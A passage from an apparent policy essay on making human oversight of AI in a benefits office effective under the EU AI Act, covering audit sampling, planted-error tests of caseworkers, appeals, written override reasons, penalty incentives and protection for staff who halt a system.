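Random review is less effective against rare corruption. If each decision has a 5 per cent chance of review, a caseworker who makes one corrupt decision has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding review. After ten corrupt decisions, the chance that at least one has been reviewed is 40 per cent, and after 50 it is 92 per cent. The office can improve the chance of detection by adding targeted checks, such as reviewing every file in which the caseworker and the applicant share an address or surname, but it should keep these checks separate from the random sample when estimating error rates.

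AESIA suggests another test, which it calls "forced error". The provider builds in a mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it to see whether overseers notice. In one of the guideline's examples, a system for awarding family aid proposes an amount that does not match the family's income and needs. The official has to recognise the error and enter the right amount.

AESIA would allow planted errors only in test environments, since in live work they could become real ones. But people may be more careful when they know they are being tested. Airport security gets around this with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, then notifies the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. The benefits office could add invented applications to the normal queue, provided that the payment software could never pay them.

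A test with only a few planted errors cannot measure one person's performance precisely. A caseworker who catches five out of 20, or 25 per cent, could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent. If all 50 caseworkers in the office took the test and caught a quarter of the errors overall, the range for the office would be about 22 to 28 per cent. The results are therefore better suited to judging whether the oversight arrangement works than to deciding whom to dismiss.

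*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and tests like these, which assess how well oversight works in its setting but take far more resources. Some basic checks take few resources, though. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned in 2025 against assuming that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override. An auditor can check this by asking a caseworker to reverse an output and seeing whether the payment changes.

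### Appeals by affected people

Applicants can find errors that an internal review misses, because they know facts about themselves that are not in the file. The woman the system confused with someone of the same name would see immediately that the salary wasn't hers.

An applicant has to know what happened before she can challenge an override. Article 26(11) in the European Commission's text requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant might learn from this that the system had recommended payment and a caseworker had refused it, which would give her a specific decision to challenge.

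Appeals reveal only some errors. Families who wrongly receive money rarely appeal, and many who are wrongly refused may not know how to appeal or may give up. An office with few appeals may therefore still be making many errors. The independent body needs authority to change the decision, and should examine the file afresh instead of checking only whether the caseworker followed procedure.

### Whether written reasons change behaviour

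A written reason helps reviewers, and having to write one can change the decision. The best evidence comes from medicine. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 American practices, published as *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. For some of them, the software asked for a written justification when they prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections, and put it in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the software noted in the record that they had given none.

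Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent among clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions. It also fell from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent in the control group, so the estimated effect of the requirement was a further fall of about 7 percentage points. This is good evidence that people do less of something when they have to explain it to others.

The trial did not involve AI, and it aimed to discourage the use of antibiotics for illnesses they usually don't help. Some overrides are corrections that the office wants, and the data-labelling experiment suggests that the extra work would deter some of those too.

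The office could reduce this effect by asking caseworkers for reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they override it. For example, the software could select one file in ten and prompt the caseworker to name the document that best supports her decision, whether or not she agrees with the system. For overrides, a short code and one sentence may be enough. The Norwegian hospital logs suggest that codes alone are risky. A full report for each override would give reviewers more detail, but probably about fewer overrides.

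### Whether penalties push overseers the wrong way

The main objection to penalties is that they distort judgement. Caseworkers will defer to the machine if managers punish mistaken overrides, and will override defensively, to protect themselves, if managers punish missed ones. Albright found that Kentucky's judges became more lenient when they could put some of the blame on an official recommendation, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

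The size of the distortion depends on how often the office discovers each kind of error. Suppose, as before, that a wrongful refusal does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Suppose also that the penalty is the same for every error, but auditors find all the wrongful payments and only one in ten wrongful refusals.

| System's recommendation | When an override prevents more harm than it causes | When an override lowers the caseworker's expected penalty |
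|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Above a 20% chance that the system is wrong | Above 91% |
| Pay | Above an 80% chance that the system is wrong | Above 9% |

A caseworker who wants to avoid punishment will let doubtful refusals stand and overturn sound payments on slight suspicion. Failure to use the override and misuse of it therefore occur in the same office and hurt the same families.

To correct this with penalties alone, the office would have to punish a wrongful refusal 40 times as heavily as a wrongful payment, which no fair employer would do. If random re-review found both kinds of error equally often, the penalty for a wrongful refusal would only need to be four times as heavy. The office should therefore fix how it detects errors before it adjusts penalties. Even then, fear of punishment may affect caseworkers more strongly than it does in this calculation.

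It is safer to leave honest errors unpunished and penalise misconduct that a reviewer can establish separately. Such misconduct includes taking a bribe, deciding a relative's case, writing a false reason, sharing a password or approving files without opening them. A caseworker can avoid all of these without becoming more or less willing to override. The AI Act's fines apply to organisations, so action against an individual would fall under employment law or, for crimes such as bribery, criminal law.

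Research on accountability gives this approach some support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission in a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for accuracy therefore does not have to make people defer. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed earlier experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that people think most carefully when they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares how they reached a decision.

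By that standard, a manager who says before an election that too many families are being paid is a poor reviewer, because caseworkers know which answer the manager wants. A reviewer from another office who asks caseworkers what evidence they considered would be better. Reviews of procedure can still become a formality if caseworkers learn which sentences satisfy the reviewer. Checking some of the stated reasons against the documents makes it harder for caseworkers to rely on stock sentences.

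### Protection for stopping a system in good faith

Fear of punishment matters most for the stop button, because everyone can see a needless stop, while an employee who hesitates can often blame the system. No clause in the AI Act protects an overseer who stops a system in good faith. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, which is different from halting a system.

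European workplace law has a closer precedent. Article 8(5) of the 1989 framework directive on health and safety at work covers workers who face serious and imminent danger to themselves or others and cannot reach their superior. Employers must ensure that these workers can take appropriate steps to avoid the danger, given their knowledge and the equipment they have. The workers must not suffer any disadvantage for doing so unless they were careless or negligent.

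This would already help someone who stops a factory robot that is about to hit a colleague, but probably not a caseworker who halts a wave of wrongful refusals. Lawmakers or employers could extend the same protection to employees who act to prevent serious harm to people's rights or income. The exception for carelessness might need narrowing, because an employee with seconds to decide cannot know whether a lawyer will later call her choice careless. A rule that protected her unless she acted dishonestly or recklessly would give her more confidence.

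An employee who stops a system out of anger could also claim good faith, so protection from penalties should depend on whether she reported the stop immediately, said what she saw and left the log intact. Reviewers can then compare her account with what was on her screen at the time. They should judge the stop by what she could have known then, even if the alarm turned out to be false.
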